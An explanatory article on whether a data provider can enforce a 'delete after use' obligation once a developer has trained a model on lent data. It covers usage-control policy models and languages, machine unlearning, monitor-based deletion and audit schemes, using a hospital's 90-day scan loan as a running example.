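# Enforcing "delete after use" on a trained model: usage control and machine unlearning

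## What do "usage control", "trained model" and "machine unlearning" mean?

Usage control is the branch of computer security that deals with what happens to data after someone receives it. A usage control policy sets out what the recipient may, must and must not do with the data. For example, a policy might restrict records to research use, allow at most three copies and require deletion within 30 days. Computer scientists developed the idea for files and database records, which a program can find and erase. It is harder to apply to machine learning, because a developer who trains a neural network on a set of records can erase every copy of them and still have a trained model that those records shaped. Machine unlearning is the field of research on how to remove the effect of chosen training data from such a model. Whether anyone can enforce "delete after use" after training depends largely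 on how well unlearning works.

Suppose a hospital lends a developer 10,000 scans for 90 days. The agreement allows the developer to train a diagnostic model on the scans but requires it to delete them when the 90 days are up. On day 90, the developer can delete the files in minutes, but it is much less clear what, if anything, it must do to the trained model.

Duties like this exist in practice. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million volunteers, used to send researchers copies of the data they needed. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote in March 2026 that researchers must delete those copies when their current projects end. Large data holders disagree about what researchers may do with models trained on their data. The US National Institutes of Health notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*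 (2025) bars researchers from keeping a generative model built on the agency's controlled-access genomic data, or the model's parameters, after the project closes. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers keep using a trained model and pass it to others, provided that nobody can extract participant-level data, or an equivalent, from it.

### From access control to usage control

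Access control determines who may open the data, by checking a password, a role or a project's approval. Once the developer has a copy of the scans on its own machines, that check no longer applies to the copy. UK Biobank ran into this limit in April 2026, when it found de-identified participant data offered for sale on a Chinese consumer website. It traced the data to particular research projects and banned the people and institutions responsible. Their projects had access to the data, and the breach was downloading it and offering it for sale.

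Usage control extends access control to that later stage. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (Akaichi and Kirrane, 2022) traces the term to Park and Sandhu, who also developed a formal model called UCON. Many of the plainer terms come from *Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006). The provider, here the hospital, releases data under a policy. The consumer, here the developer, receives and uses it. An obligation is an action the consumer must perform as a condition of using the data. *Distributed Usage Control* distinguishes obligations, which bind the consumer's future conduct, from provisions, which the consumer must meet before the provider releases the data, such as signing an agreement.

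Obligations can fall due before, during or after use. Akaichi and Kirrane give the example of a marketing company that may download household electricity data but must delete it within ten days. "Delete after use" is a post-use obligation, which makes it harder to enforce. If someone breaks a rule during use, the system can cut off their access, but that has little effect on a developer who has finished with the scans and no longer needs access.

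Deletion duties are common enough that standard templates exist for them. The International Data Spaces Association (IDSA) promotes standards for exchanging data between organisations, and *Data usage control* (Turkmayali, 2023) lists "use data and delete it afterward" among its policy templates. IDSA's *IDS Usage Control Contract* allows three versions: deletion immediately after use, after a delay, or before a deadline, which is the version the hospital has chosen.

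In computer security, a reference monitor applies the policy. It is a trusted component that monitors requests and events and allows them, blocks them or triggers actions such as deletion. The US government's catalogue of security controls, in an entry reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Current designs follow the same pattern. For example, *Developing an Operational Model for an Internet of Data Based Trusted Data* (2026), a plan for data sharing in vocational education, puts a policy engine in front of every request to reject and log any that break the provider's rules.

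Deleting stored data by a deadline is simple. IDSA's *IDS Usage Control Policies* describes a scheduled routine that checks whether the agreed interval has passed and, if so, deletes the data. The routine only needs a way to find the file. After training, however, the scans have also affected the model, and the routine can't locate that effect by file name.

### What training does with a scan

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers that control how strongly each calculation feeds into the next. The weights determine the network's behaviour. A training procedure sets them using examples, and the resulting network is called a trained model.

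As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe the procedure, it starts from random weights. The training program takes a small batch of examples, perhaps 32 scans, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Each weight moves a short distance the other way. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, write this step as an equation, which amounts to:

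w(t+1) = w(t) − η × (average gradient over the batch)

Here w(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, and the learning rate η is a small number that sets the length of each step.

With 10,000 scans in batches of 32, one pass through the data takes 313 steps. If the developer makes 50 passes, training takes 15,650 steps. Each scan is used directly in 50 of them, each time combined with the other scans in its batch, and each of those 50 steps can change many of the weights at once. Every later step starts from the changed weights, so the scan also affects steps that don't use it.

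A model with a single weight, w, shows why this makes simple subtraction fail. Let the model's prediction be w, and let the gradient for each scan be w minus the correct value. Start at w = 0 with η = 0.5 and train on one scan at a time. Scan A has the correct value 1, so its gradient is −1 and w moves to 0.5. Scan B has the correct value 3, so its gradient is −2.5 and w moves to 1.75. Subtracting A's update of 0.5 to remove its influence leaves w at 1.25, but training on B alone would have moved w from 0 to 1.5. The results differ because B's update depended on the weight A had left.

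The influence of a piece of training data is the difference it made to the model's weights or behaviour. Scan A's influence is 0.25, the difference between 1.75 and 1.5, although A's own step moved the weight by twice as much. Anybody can work this out on paper for one weight and two scans, but Bourtoule and colleagues argue that no efficient calculation gives the answer for millions of weights and 15,650 steps. The training program also draws its batches at random, which adds to the difficulty. The model contains no separate record of scan A that the developer could find and erase.

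The model can still harm the patients. Neural networks can memorise some of their training examples, so Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, call it "relatively meaningless" to remove only the raw data from the developer's databases. An older medical case suggests the same risk. An attacker who had a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin and some demographic facts about a patient could infer that patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. The case is not conclusive, because part of that accuracy may come from patterns common to many patients rather than from any one patient's record.

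### Machine unlearning

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) named a new line of research, machine unlearning, and gave the warfarin case as one of the reasons for it. Systems copy data, summarise it and train models on it. Deleting the original leaves everything derived from it, which Cao and Yang call its "lineage", in place. They wanted systems that could forget an item together with its lineage and then run as if the item had never existed. They also foresaw an arrangement close to the hospital's, in which people rent out the right to use their data without giving up ownership.

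Cao and Yang's method suits algorithms that depend on their training data only through a small number of sums. To forget an item, the program subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model, much as one can correct an average after removing an entry. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took more than a day and unlearning took less than a second. The method does not suit neural networks because, as the one-weight example shows, a scan's contribution depends on what came before it. Bourtoule and colleagues note that there is no efficient way to convert deep networks to the form the method needs. According to Columbia University, Cao and Yang's paper received a Test of Time award from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

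Data protection law turned machine unlearning into a research field. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data, with exceptions. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that machine learning researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on the data, though lawyers still dispute this. Scrapping a whole model because one person out of thousands objects would be extreme, so researchers looked for a more targeted method. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) was prompted by an email in which UK Biobank told researchers that some participants had withdrawn and that nobody could use their data any longer.

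Because of this origin, most of the research deals with individuals who withdraw a few records at a time. Bourtoule and colleagues, for instance, tested their method on 8, 18 and 39 requests in different settings. The hospital, by contrast, withdraws 10,000 scans on one day, under a contract, and both sides have known the date from the start.

The definitions carry over unchanged. Let D be all the training data and A the training procedure. The forget set F is the training data to remove, and the retain set D \ F is the training data that stays. The original model is A(D), and the retrained reference model is A(D \ F), the model that the same procedure would give on the retain set alone. Unlearning tries to turn A(D) into a model that nobody could tell apart from A(D \ F). *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) still uses a similar definition and calls the two parties "data provider" and "model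 trainer", which fits the hospital and the developer well.

Training involves chance, so running it twice on the same data gives two different models. The reference is therefore, strictly speaking, the distribution of models that retraining might produce. Ginart and colleagues count a deletion as exact only if its results follow that distribution. Looser standards accept a result that comes close, with or without a proof of how close.

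In the hospital example, the forget set is all 10,000 scans. If the developer used no other data, the retain set is empty and the reference is a useless network with random weights, so unlearning amounts to discarding the model. The harder and more common case is a developer who mixed the hospital's scans with others that it may keep. Retraining on only those others would certainly remove the hospital's influence, so researchers often call it the "gold standard". But it requires repeating the whole training run, which is the main thing unlearning research tries to avoid.

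### Three things that "make the model forget" can mean

The phrase covers more than one request. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing training data's effect on a model from suppressing content in its outputs, and specific pieces of data from general concepts. These distinctions yield three different demands in the hospital's case.

The hospital might ask the developer to remove the influence of particular records. The target is then a list of 10,000 files, and the retrained reference model is the standard for success.

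It might instead ask for the removal of a piece of knowledge, such as what a certain tumour looks like on a scan. No list of files corresponds to this knowledge, because scans from other hospitals show the same tumour, and a model retrained without the 10,000 would probably still recognise it. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about Spiderman. A developer can remove every copyrighted image of the character from the training data, and the retrained model may still draw something very like him from what remains. Much recent work on language models nevertheless aims to remove knowledge. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), a request names a set of entities, and the forget set is whatever the model knows about them. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) lists suppressing unsafe knowledge and complying with privacy law among the current uses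 of unlearning.

Or the hospital might only want to stop the model from producing certain outputs, such as anything resembling one of its patients' scans. A filter between the model and its users can do much of this without changing the model's weights. Further training can also make an output rarer while the information behind it stays in the network. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested whether such information remained by finding internal features tied to the forgotten material and adjusting them while the model ran. This restored accuracy on the forget set, even in models that had passed the usual tests of their outputs.

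The agreement requires the developer to delete specific records, the scans, and the hospital has no claim to general medical knowledge about tumours. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) defines erasure in a way that fits this reading: afterwards, the holder's internal state and future behaviour should not depend on the erased data, except through effects that the data has already had on other parties. By that definition, the developer may keep a model that is good at finding tumours, as long as the model does not depend on these 10,000 scans. Adding an output filter to the old model would not be enough, because the model's weights would still depend on the scans.

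## Can the usage control model express "delete after use"?

A reference monitor can apply the hospital's rule only if someone has written it in a form the monitor can process. The best-known formal model of usage control cannot directly express the rule. Several later policy languages can, although their designers intended them for files and records.

### The UCON_ABC model

*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) combines access control, digital rights management and privacy protection in one framework. A, B and C stand for authorizations, obligations and conditions. A subject is someone who wants to use something, an object is the thing they want to use, and a right is a kind of use, such as reading or printing. Subjects and objects have attributes, properties that the monitor can look up. In the hospital's case, the developer is the subject, the scans are the object and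 training is the right. The developer's attributes might include an approved project, and the scans' attributes might include the type of research the patients agreed to.

The monitor can test a request in three ways. An authorization compares attributes to check, for example, whether the project matches the patients' consent. An obligation checks whether someone has performed a required action, such as accepting a licence. A condition checks circumstances outside the subject's control, such as the time of day.

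Each test can run before the use starts or while it continues. Park and Sandhu write an authorization before use as:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Subject s may exercise right r on object o only if the test preA succeeds on their attributes. The arrow makes this a necessary condition, so other rules can still block the request. An ongoing authorization lets the request through and keeps checking:

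stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

If the test onA fails, the monitor withdraws the right and the use stops.

Attributes can also change as a result of the use itself. A prepaid e-book service reduces the reader's credit before reading starts, and a metered music service adds to the listener's bill after the music ends. Combining the kind of test, its timing and the timing of any attribute update gives 16 basic models:

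| Test | No update | Update before use | Update during use | Update after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization before use | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Ongoing authorization | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Obligation before use | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Ongoing obligation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Condition before use | yes | – | – | – |
| Ongoing condition | yes | – | – | – |

An update during use has little point if the monitor makes no decision during use, and conditions cannot change attributes by definition.

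With these models, the hospital can set an ongoing condition that today's date is no later than day 90, which would stop the developer from training on the scans after that day. But the condition only ends the right to use the scans, and the developer would still have its copy.

### Why deletion falls outside the core models

Park and Sandhu define an obligation as something that must happen before or during use. None of their 16 models includes an action required after use ends. An obligation before use specifies who must act, on what, and how. The person who must act can be someone other than the requester, as when a parent consents for a child. An ongoing obligation also specifies a time, as when a free internet service requires users to keep an advertisement open while they are connected.

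The last column of the table covers attribute updates after use. The system makes these updates, for example by adding to a bill, and they don't require the subject to do anything. Some later accounts are less clear about this. Hariri (2024), in *Extensible Model and Policy Engine for Usage Control and Policy-Based Governance*, describes UCON as having a "post" phase with its own rules, but the 2004 paper has only attribute updates at that stage.

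Park and Sandhu did consider actions that fall due later. In a footnote, they introduce "global" obligations, such as a monthly report that a user must file to keep a library subscription. These affect only future requests, and Park and Sandhu leave them out of the core models. They also exclude duties, which an organisation assigns to people whether or not they request anything, because including them would add "unnecessary complexity". The hospital's rule resembles a global obligation in that it arises from a request, but it also resembles a duty because it binds the developer even if the developer never asks for anything again.

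The exclusion follows from a basic assumption of the model that every decision belongs to a particular request. In *A Policy Language for Distributed Usage Control* (2007), Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues distinguish usage restrictions ("if this condition holds, do not use the data") from action requirements ("if this condition holds, do this"). UCON handles usage restrictions well, but Hilty and colleagues point out that it cannot cover a requirement to delete data after 30 days whether or not anyone uses the data in that time.

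### The nearest encoding

One workaround is to turn the action requirement into a usage restriction. Suppose the hospital releases the scans in ten batches of 1,000 and makes deletion of each batch a precondition for receiving another. An attribute, last(s), records the latest batch that subject s received. The rule for any later batch b is then:

allowed(s, b, read) ⇒ preFulfilled(s, last(s), delete)

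In the usage control model, preFulfilled checks whether s has performed the action. When the monitor allows the request, it updates last(s) to b. This is a legitimate UCON_ABC policy with an obligation and an update, both before use.

The rule works for nine batches. After the tenth, it has no effect until the developer makes an eleventh request, and a developer with all the data it needs has no reason to make one. In the original example, the hospital hands over all 10,000 scans at once, so there is only one request and the rule never requires any deletion. The developer can keep the scans without breaking the rule, because the formula limits what the monitor may allow and the developer makes no further requests.

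The encoding also ties deletion to the wrong date, since a developer that returns on day 200 can delete the previous batch on day 199 and still qualify. It would also disrupt training, because the developer in the earlier example passes through the whole dataset 50 times. It puts some pressure on a consumer that depends on a steady supply of new data, such as a library subscriber, but that isn't the hospital's situation.

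The hospital could avoid the need for another request by treating storage as a use. Park and Sandhu let each application define its own rights, so the policy could include a right called "retain":

stopped(developer, scans, retain) ⇐ today > day 90

This is arguably closer to what the hospital wants, because ending retention can only mean deletion. But the monitor now does the deleting when it withdraws a right, and the developer is no longer obliged to delete anything. The approach assumes a monitor that controls the developer's storage, and Park and Sandhu deliberately leave how such a monitor works out of their model.

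### Is a trained model a "derivative object"?

On day 90 the developer has a trained model as well as a copy of the scans, and UCON's concept of a derivative object might cover the model. Park and Sandhu define a derivative object as one created because somebody obtained or exercised rights on an original object. Their example is the usage log created by playing an MP3 file. The log contains none of the music, whereas a derivative work in digital rights management includes parts of the original. Park and Sandhu want derivative objects to be subject to usage control just as originals are.

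A trained model easily fits the UCON_ABC definition of a derivative object, because the developer exercised a right to train on the scans and the model exists as a result. Applying this definition doesn't require working out how much of any scan survives in the weights, as the narrower definition would. However, it covers almost anything, including a table of average tumour sizes and the payment record for access to the scans. As a derivative object, the model can have its own policy, but UCON_ABC has no rule that carries a policy on the scans over to the model.

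Usage control may also put the wrong party in control of the diagnostic model. For derivative objects, Park and Sandhu describe a "reverse" form of usage control in which the provider and consumer swap roles. A listener who must send a usage log to a music distributor becomes the provider of that log and might, for example, have the right to delete her identity from it. If the same swap applied to the hospital's case, the developer would be the provider of the model and could set the terms for the hospital. That seems wrong. The swap makes sense for the log because it is about the listener, but any personal information in the model is about the patients.

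Two other parts of the paper suit the hospital better. If one object includes others, the terms on which the included objects were provided limit the provider's control over the whole. The people an object identifies, whom the paper calls "identifiee subjects", also have rights over it. Either could give the hospital or its patients some control over the model. But both depend on whether the model contains the scans or identifiable information from them, which a policy model can't determine.

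### Obligations that fall due later

Other researchers soon added obligations after use, which UCON_ABC had left out. *A general obligation model and continuity* (Katt, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) extended UCON's obligations. According to Hariri, this version lets a policy require the system to delete a file after a session ends. It separates trusted obligations, which the system performs itself and need not check, from untrusted ones, which somebody has to verify. *An obligation model bridging access control policies and privacy policies* (2008) added obligations after use to a role-based model for privacy.

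The line between the types is less clear than these papers might suggest. A contributor to an OASIS mailing list about XACML, a standard language for access control, cited a guarantee to delete data after 30 days as an example of an obligation that takes effect after access, then added that it could also count as an obligation before access. Both readings make sense, because the promise is made before access and the deletion happens after it. UCON_ABC can require the developer to sign a promise to delete, just as it can require acceptance of a licence, but it cannot require the developer to keep that promise.

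Hariri's own model, UCON+, drops the fixed sequence of phases and lets each application define its own. A data hub, for example, gives every data object four phases: collection, retention, processing and destruction. Destruction then has its own policies and doesn't have to be tied to someone's next request. Hariri also describes a system by Baldi and colleagues that arranges authorizations in a tree, so that withdrawing one withdraws all those that depend on it. A hospital could use such a tree to make the right to run the model depend on the right to hold the scans. On day 90 the developer would lose both rights, but the model's weights would not change.

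### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Hilty and colleagues took a different approach with the Obligation Specification Language (OSL). It is a temporal logic, meaning a formal language for statements about what happens at different times. A trace lists the events that occur at each time step, and a policy is a set of formulas that the trace must satisfy. With steps of one day, "delete the scans within 30 days" becomes:

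(developer, within(30, Efst((delete, {(object, scans)}))))

The first element names the party with the obligation. The innermost part describes an event called "delete" whose object is the scans, and Efst picks out the step at which that event starts. The operator within(30, …) requires the event to start at least once in 30 steps, which by definition means now or after 1 to 29 steps. The count starts when the developer has received the data and committed to the terms. For the hospital's rule, 90 replaces 30. No further request is necessary, and a developer that does nothing for 90 days violates the formula.

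OSL can also tie the deadline to the use itself:

always(implies(Efst((train, {(object, scans)})), within(30, Efst((delete, {(object, scans)})))))

Under this version, the developer must delete the scans within 30 days of starting any training run.

Both formulas need their time limit. If the rule were only "delete after use", the developer could always say it would delete the scans later, and no finite record could prove a violation. Under the hospital's 90-day limit, the developer breaks the rule if it has not deleted the scans by the deadline. Hilty and colleagues interviewed public administrations, health care providers, military organisations and companies about their requirements, and found none that called for an action "eventually" without a limit.

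*Mechanisms for Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and colleagues, 2008) gives an example of a matching instruction to the monitor, called "Eraser", which deletes an object if it was stored a set number of days ago and hasn't been deleted since. Most of the paper's other mechanisms respond to an attempted use, but Eraser needs only the passage of time.

OSL has two weaknesses that matter here. First, it doesn't track the status of an obligation. Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues address this in *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) by giving each obligation a start time and a deadline and comparing it with a log of dated events. The hospital's rule would be active during the loan, fulfilled once the log recorded a deletion, and violated if day 90 passed without one.

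The other weakness, which is more serious for a trained model, is that an OSL policy declares the names and parameters of its events but not their meaning. Hilty and colleagues acknowledge that vendors usually decide what an abstract event corresponds to in a real system, and that they don't do so transparently. "Delete" could mean removing a file from a directory or overwriting the disk. As long as "delete" refers only to the scans, the developer can satisfy the formula without changing the model.

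### Deletion in ODRL and data spaces

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for writing permissions, prohibitions and duties that software can read. It has a built-in delete action. If the loan began on 1 January 2027, the hospital's rule would look roughly like this:

```
"obligation": [{
  "assigner": "hospital",
  "assignee": "developer",
  "target": "scans",
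  "action": "delete",
  "constraint": [{
    "leftOperand": "dateTime",
    "operator": "lteq",
    "rightOperand": "2027-03-31"
  }]
}]
```

The constraint means "on or before 31 March 2027", which is day 90. A reader would probably take that as a deadline, but it could also be the date the rule expires. Steinert and Tebernum's *Enhancing Data Governance in Data Trustees Through ODRL-Based End-of-Life Policies* (2025) describes the date that way in a note on an example deletion policy with a similar constraint. On that reading, a developer who waited until 1 April would have no duty left to perform. Akaichi and colleagues observe that ODRL has no official formal semantics, which makes it hard to reason rigorously about start times and deadlines. OSL is harder to read but doesn't have this ambiguity.

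IDSA bases its contract language on ODRL, and users can combine its "Delete Data" template with others. One of these requires the consumer to pass a policy on to any third party before sharing the data. If the developer gave the scans to a subcontractor, the contract could require the developer to pass on the deletion rule first. This template covers shared data, but a model trained on the data is a different object from the data itself.

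### What the languages still lack

Steinert and Tebernum point out that ODRL's delete action doesn't specify the reason for the deletion, the method, any proof that it happened, or what to do about data that depends on the deleted data. Their proposed extension fills some of these gaps by letting a policy give a reason, such as withdrawn consent, and choose a level of destruction, from ordinary deletion to overwriting or physically destroying the storage medium. A policy can also identify a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents.

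The destruction levels describe what happens to stored data, not to a model trained on it, and the hash of a scan does not help locate the scan's influence on the weights. Steinert and Tebernum interviewed nine experts about the extension. Several raised the problem of derived products, such as combined datasets and trained AI models, which they considered important but possibly beyond the scope of a first vocabulary. Steinert and Tebernum also name complex data dependencies and proof of deletion as areas for further work.

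One of their smaller additions, a "strict" flag that a policy can include, could be useful if someone defined a term for unlearning. The flag means that a system should act automatically only if it can interpret every term in the rule. Without it, an older system might delete the scans, ignore an unfamiliar instruction about the model and report that it had finished.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Durable Data Usage Policies across AI Model Supply Chain* that every dataset and model should have a policy attached. Anything derived from them should receive a policy based on those of its inputs and the step that produced it. Training on the scans would then automatically generate terms for the model. This proposal goes further than UCON, where derivative objects are subject to control but don't inherit any particular rules.

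However, this short position paper doesn't work out what a deletion duty should become. "Delete the scans by day 90" could turn into "delete the model by day 90", "remove the scans' influence by day 90" or no duty at all. Large data holders already disagree, and the US National Institutes of Health and UK Biobank have different rules. The word "delete" doesn't specify which rule applies, so the provider has to pick one, which software can then apply.

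Work on policy terms for AI has so far focused on whether training is allowed. W3C's *ODRL AI Vocabulary Profile*, which its editors label a very early draft, proposes actions for uses such as AI training, data mining and indexing. Its example permits training on a dataset for research and development and prohibits a separate use called AI augmentation. The hospital could combine a permission to train with ODRL's existing duty to delete, but the draft has no term for removing data from a trained model.

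The hospital could still write such a duty today by inventing the term itself. In OSL, the full rule might be:

(developer, and(within(90, Efst((delete, {(object, scans)}))), within(90, Efst((unlearn, {(object, model), (data, scans)})))))

The grammar can express this duty once the policy declares an "unlearn" event with those parameters. The formula specifies who must act, on which model and by when, but not what the developer must do to the weights for the event to count as having happened.

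## What does enforcing a deletion duty require?

A hospital that shares scans with a developer can enforce "delete after use" on ordinary files in two ways. It can have a monitor on the developer's machines delete the scans at the deadline, or it can check afterwards whether the developer deleted them and impose a penalty if it did not. Computer scientists have worked out in detail the conditions under which both methods can work for files. With a trained model, the hardest condition to meet is that somebody can tell whether the data is gone.

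### What a monitor can enforce by blocking

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that forbid some "bad thing" from ever happening. An execution σ that breaks a safety property P does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair the breach:

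σ ∉ P ⇒ for some i, σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. "Do not train on the scans after day 90" is a safety property, because once a training run on day 91 violates it, no later step can undo the violation. "Delete the scans eventually" is not a safety property, because after any finite number of steps the scans could still be deleted later.

A deadline turns the deletion duty into a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce it by blocking. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program does not help, because time keeps passing. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, halting would work, because a halted program takes no more steps.

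*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives a general theory of which policies a monitor can enforce. It separates events the monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. The monitor must stop every execution that breaks the policy and never stop one that complies. Under these conditions, a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request".

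Their proof also applies to the hospital example. Suppose the loan runs from 1 January to 31 March 2027, with a tick at each midnight. After 89 ticks it is 31 March, and a developer that still has the scans has not broken the rule, so the monitor must let the execution continue. If the next event is another tick, the monitor cannot block it, and the developer is in breach. Halting the developer's computers a day earlier would not help, because the scans would still be on their disks.

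To meet the deadline, the monitor must be able to cause deletion. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) calls an event "suppressable" if the monitor can prevent it and "causable" if the monitor can bring it about. If deletion is causable, the monitor can wait until 31 March and delete the scans itself, whatever the developer wants. Which events are causable depends on the system and its connection to the monitor. File systems have a delete command that a monitor can call, but an "unlearn" event would be causable only if the developer's system had a procedure for it.

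Schneider also describes rules that can't be checked from the record of a single execution. Whether a program leaks a secret through its output depends partly on what the output would have been in other possible executions. Unlearning seems similar, because its usual standard compares the developer's model with the models that retraining on the retain set would have produced. Schneider observes that monitors meant to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, whose violation can be detected in a single execution. The equivalent for unlearning would be "destroy the model" or "retrain from scratch without the scans", and a monitor could confirm either from a record of events. But a stricter rule also forbids harmless conduct, such as keeping a model that no longer depends on the scans.

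### Deletion by a monitor: the Eraser

The "Eraser" of Pretschner and colleagues is a monitor rule that causes deletion. Like their other mechanisms, it has a trigger, a condition and an action. Its trigger is an empty event that occurs at every time step, so the monitor checks the condition even if the developer does nothing. For an object x and a period of n days, the condition is:

before⁻(n, Efst((store, {(obj, x)}))) ∧ ¬within⁻(n, Efst((delete, {(obj, x)})))

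The minus signs mark operators that look back in time. The first half holds if somebody stored x n days ago, and the second half holds if nobody has deleted it in the n days since. The provider configures the Eraser by filling in x and n. In the hospital's case it would work as follows:

1. The scans arrive on 1 January, and the monitor records a "store" event.
2. At each daily step, the monitor checks both halves of the condition against its record.
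3. If the developer deletes the scans early, the second half fails and the Eraser never acts.
4. Otherwise, when n days have passed, the monitor issues an attempt to delete the scans. The system carries it out unless another mechanism interferes.

The hospital needs n = 89 rather than the obvious 90, because 90 days after 1 January is 1 April, which is a day late.

With the Eraser in place, the scans disappear on time whether or not the developer cooperates. That guarantee rests on several assumptions:

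- The scans go into a secure store, and every use of them passes through the monitor's mechanisms on the way out. Pretschner and colleagues acknowledge that the secure store "may seem like a strong assumption".
- The developer cannot alter the monitor, its clock or its record of past events. Schneider calls for this kind of isolation between any monitor and the program it controls.
- The monitor is running on the right day. The first half of the condition is true on only one day, so a monitor that was off that day would have to work through the missed steps later.
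- The monitor can cause a deletion, and no other rule forbids it. *A Trustworthy Usage Control Enforcement Framework* lists both "don't delete for five years" and "delete data within thirty days" as typical requirements, and a medical developer could easily face one of each. Pretschner and colleagues simply exclude conflicts between mechanisms.
- The "delete" event covers every copy. Schneider makes a similar point about a rule against sending messages, which works only if its author has identified every way the system can send one.
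- The hospital has reliable information about which mechanisms the developer's machines are running.
- Nobody copies the scans by a route that the computer does not control. Pretschner and colleagues concede that a user can always photograph a screen.

The assumption about copies is hard to meet even without machine learning. Large systems keep copies in memory, caches, disks, tapes and distant data centres for speed and reliability. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019) reports that deleting customer data from Google Cloud could take up to 180 days. On such a system, an Eraser that acted on the last day of a 90-day loan might not finish until half a year later. Even if the developer started deleting the scans on the day it received them, it might miss the deadline. A realistic contract would therefore have to specify whether the deadline applies to the start of deletion or to the removal of the last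 backup.

### Duties the provider cannot observe

In many loans the provider has no monitor on the consumer's machines. Hilty, Basin and Pretschner (2005), in *On Obligations*, examine this situation. Their reference monitor belongs to the provider and observes only its own actions and the messages it exchanges with others. They sort obligations by whether they have a time limit and whether the provider's monitor can observe compliance:

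| | Observable by the provider | Not observable by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Limited in time | Pay a fee within a set number of days | Delete the data within a set number of days |
| Not limited in time | Request the data again at least every 30 days | Use the data only for statistics; never pass it on |

The deletion duty has a time limit, so it can be checked on a definite day. But the hospital's monitor receives nothing on that day, whether the developer has deleted the scans or kept them. Hilty and colleagues therefore use "enforcement" broadly, to include penalising a breach after it happens. They propose three ways to replace a duty the provider cannot observe with requirements it can observe, and they warn that the replacement usually only approximates the original.

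One way to enforce a deletion duty is for the provider to demand evidence of compliance from the consumer. Before receiving the data, the consumer signs a binding agreement to be audited. The provider can check the signature before releasing anything, then order audits at random or when it suspects a breach.

The provider can instead require the consumer to push evidence, for example by delivering a report from an independent auditor. The provider can then see when a report is missing. Pushing evidence costs more than pulling it because every consumer needs an audit, whereas a provider that pulls evidence can audit a sample.

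The remaining option is to confine the data in an environment that restricts its use, as digital rights management does for films and music. Hilty and colleagues were unsure how well this would work for data protection, because a user can re-record anything that leaves the environment. They thought it would at least support the other two methods and prevent careless breaches. Confinement is harder still when the scans are lent for training, because the developer borrows them to produce a model and take it away.

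### The 90-day audit

Hilty and colleagues work through an example that has the same time limit as the hospital's loan. Government agency A holds sensitive records about citizens and releases one of them, written "rec" below, to agency B. The policy requires B to have the role of statistician, A to notify the record's owner, and B to delete the record after at most 90 days. With one time step per day, the policy is:

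@A[authorize(B, rec)] ⇒ @A[role(B, statistician)] ∧ @A[X snd(Owner, released(rec, B))] ∧ @B[F≤90 del(rec)]

The notation @A[…] marks a statement about agency A's state and actions. X means "at the next step", F≤90 means "at some point within 90 steps", and snd means sending a message. A can observe everything in the formula except the last part, which concerns what B does on its own machines.

Agency A therefore settles for a weaker goal, called G1. If B has not deleted the record in 90 days, A will penalise B within another 30:

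@B[G≤90 ¬del(rec)] ⇒ @A[X⁹⁰ F≤30 penalize(B, pen)]

G≤90 means "throughout the next 90 steps", and X⁹⁰ means "90 steps later". To reach this goal, Hilty and colleagues replace the deletion duty with three requirements, in which T is a trusted auditor and "duty" stands for the text of the original obligation:

- P1: @B[snd(A, accept(duty, pull, pen))]
- P2: @A[X⁹⁰ (investigate ⇔ snd(T, reqAudit(duty)))]
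- P3: @A[X⁹¹ (rcv(T, viol(duty)) ⇒ X penalize(B, pen))]

Under P1, B must accept the audit procedure and the penalty before it gets access. Under P2, A requests an audit on day 90 if and only if "investigate" is true. This condition can represent a random draw or a suspicion. Under P3, if the auditor reports a violation on day 91, A imposes the penalty on day 92.

Agency A can observe everything in these three requirements. They are not enough to reach G1, however, because nothing in them links the auditor's report to what B actually did. Hilty and colleagues supply that link as an assumption, A1:

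(@A[snd(T, reqAudit(duty))] ∧ ¬@B[P≤90 del(rec)]) ⇒ @T[X snd(A, viol(duty))]

P≤90 means "at some point in the last 90 steps". If A requests an audit and B has not deleted the record in that time, the auditor reports a violation the next day. Hilty and colleagues show that G1 follows from A1 and the three requirements, as long as A requests an audit whenever there is a violation.

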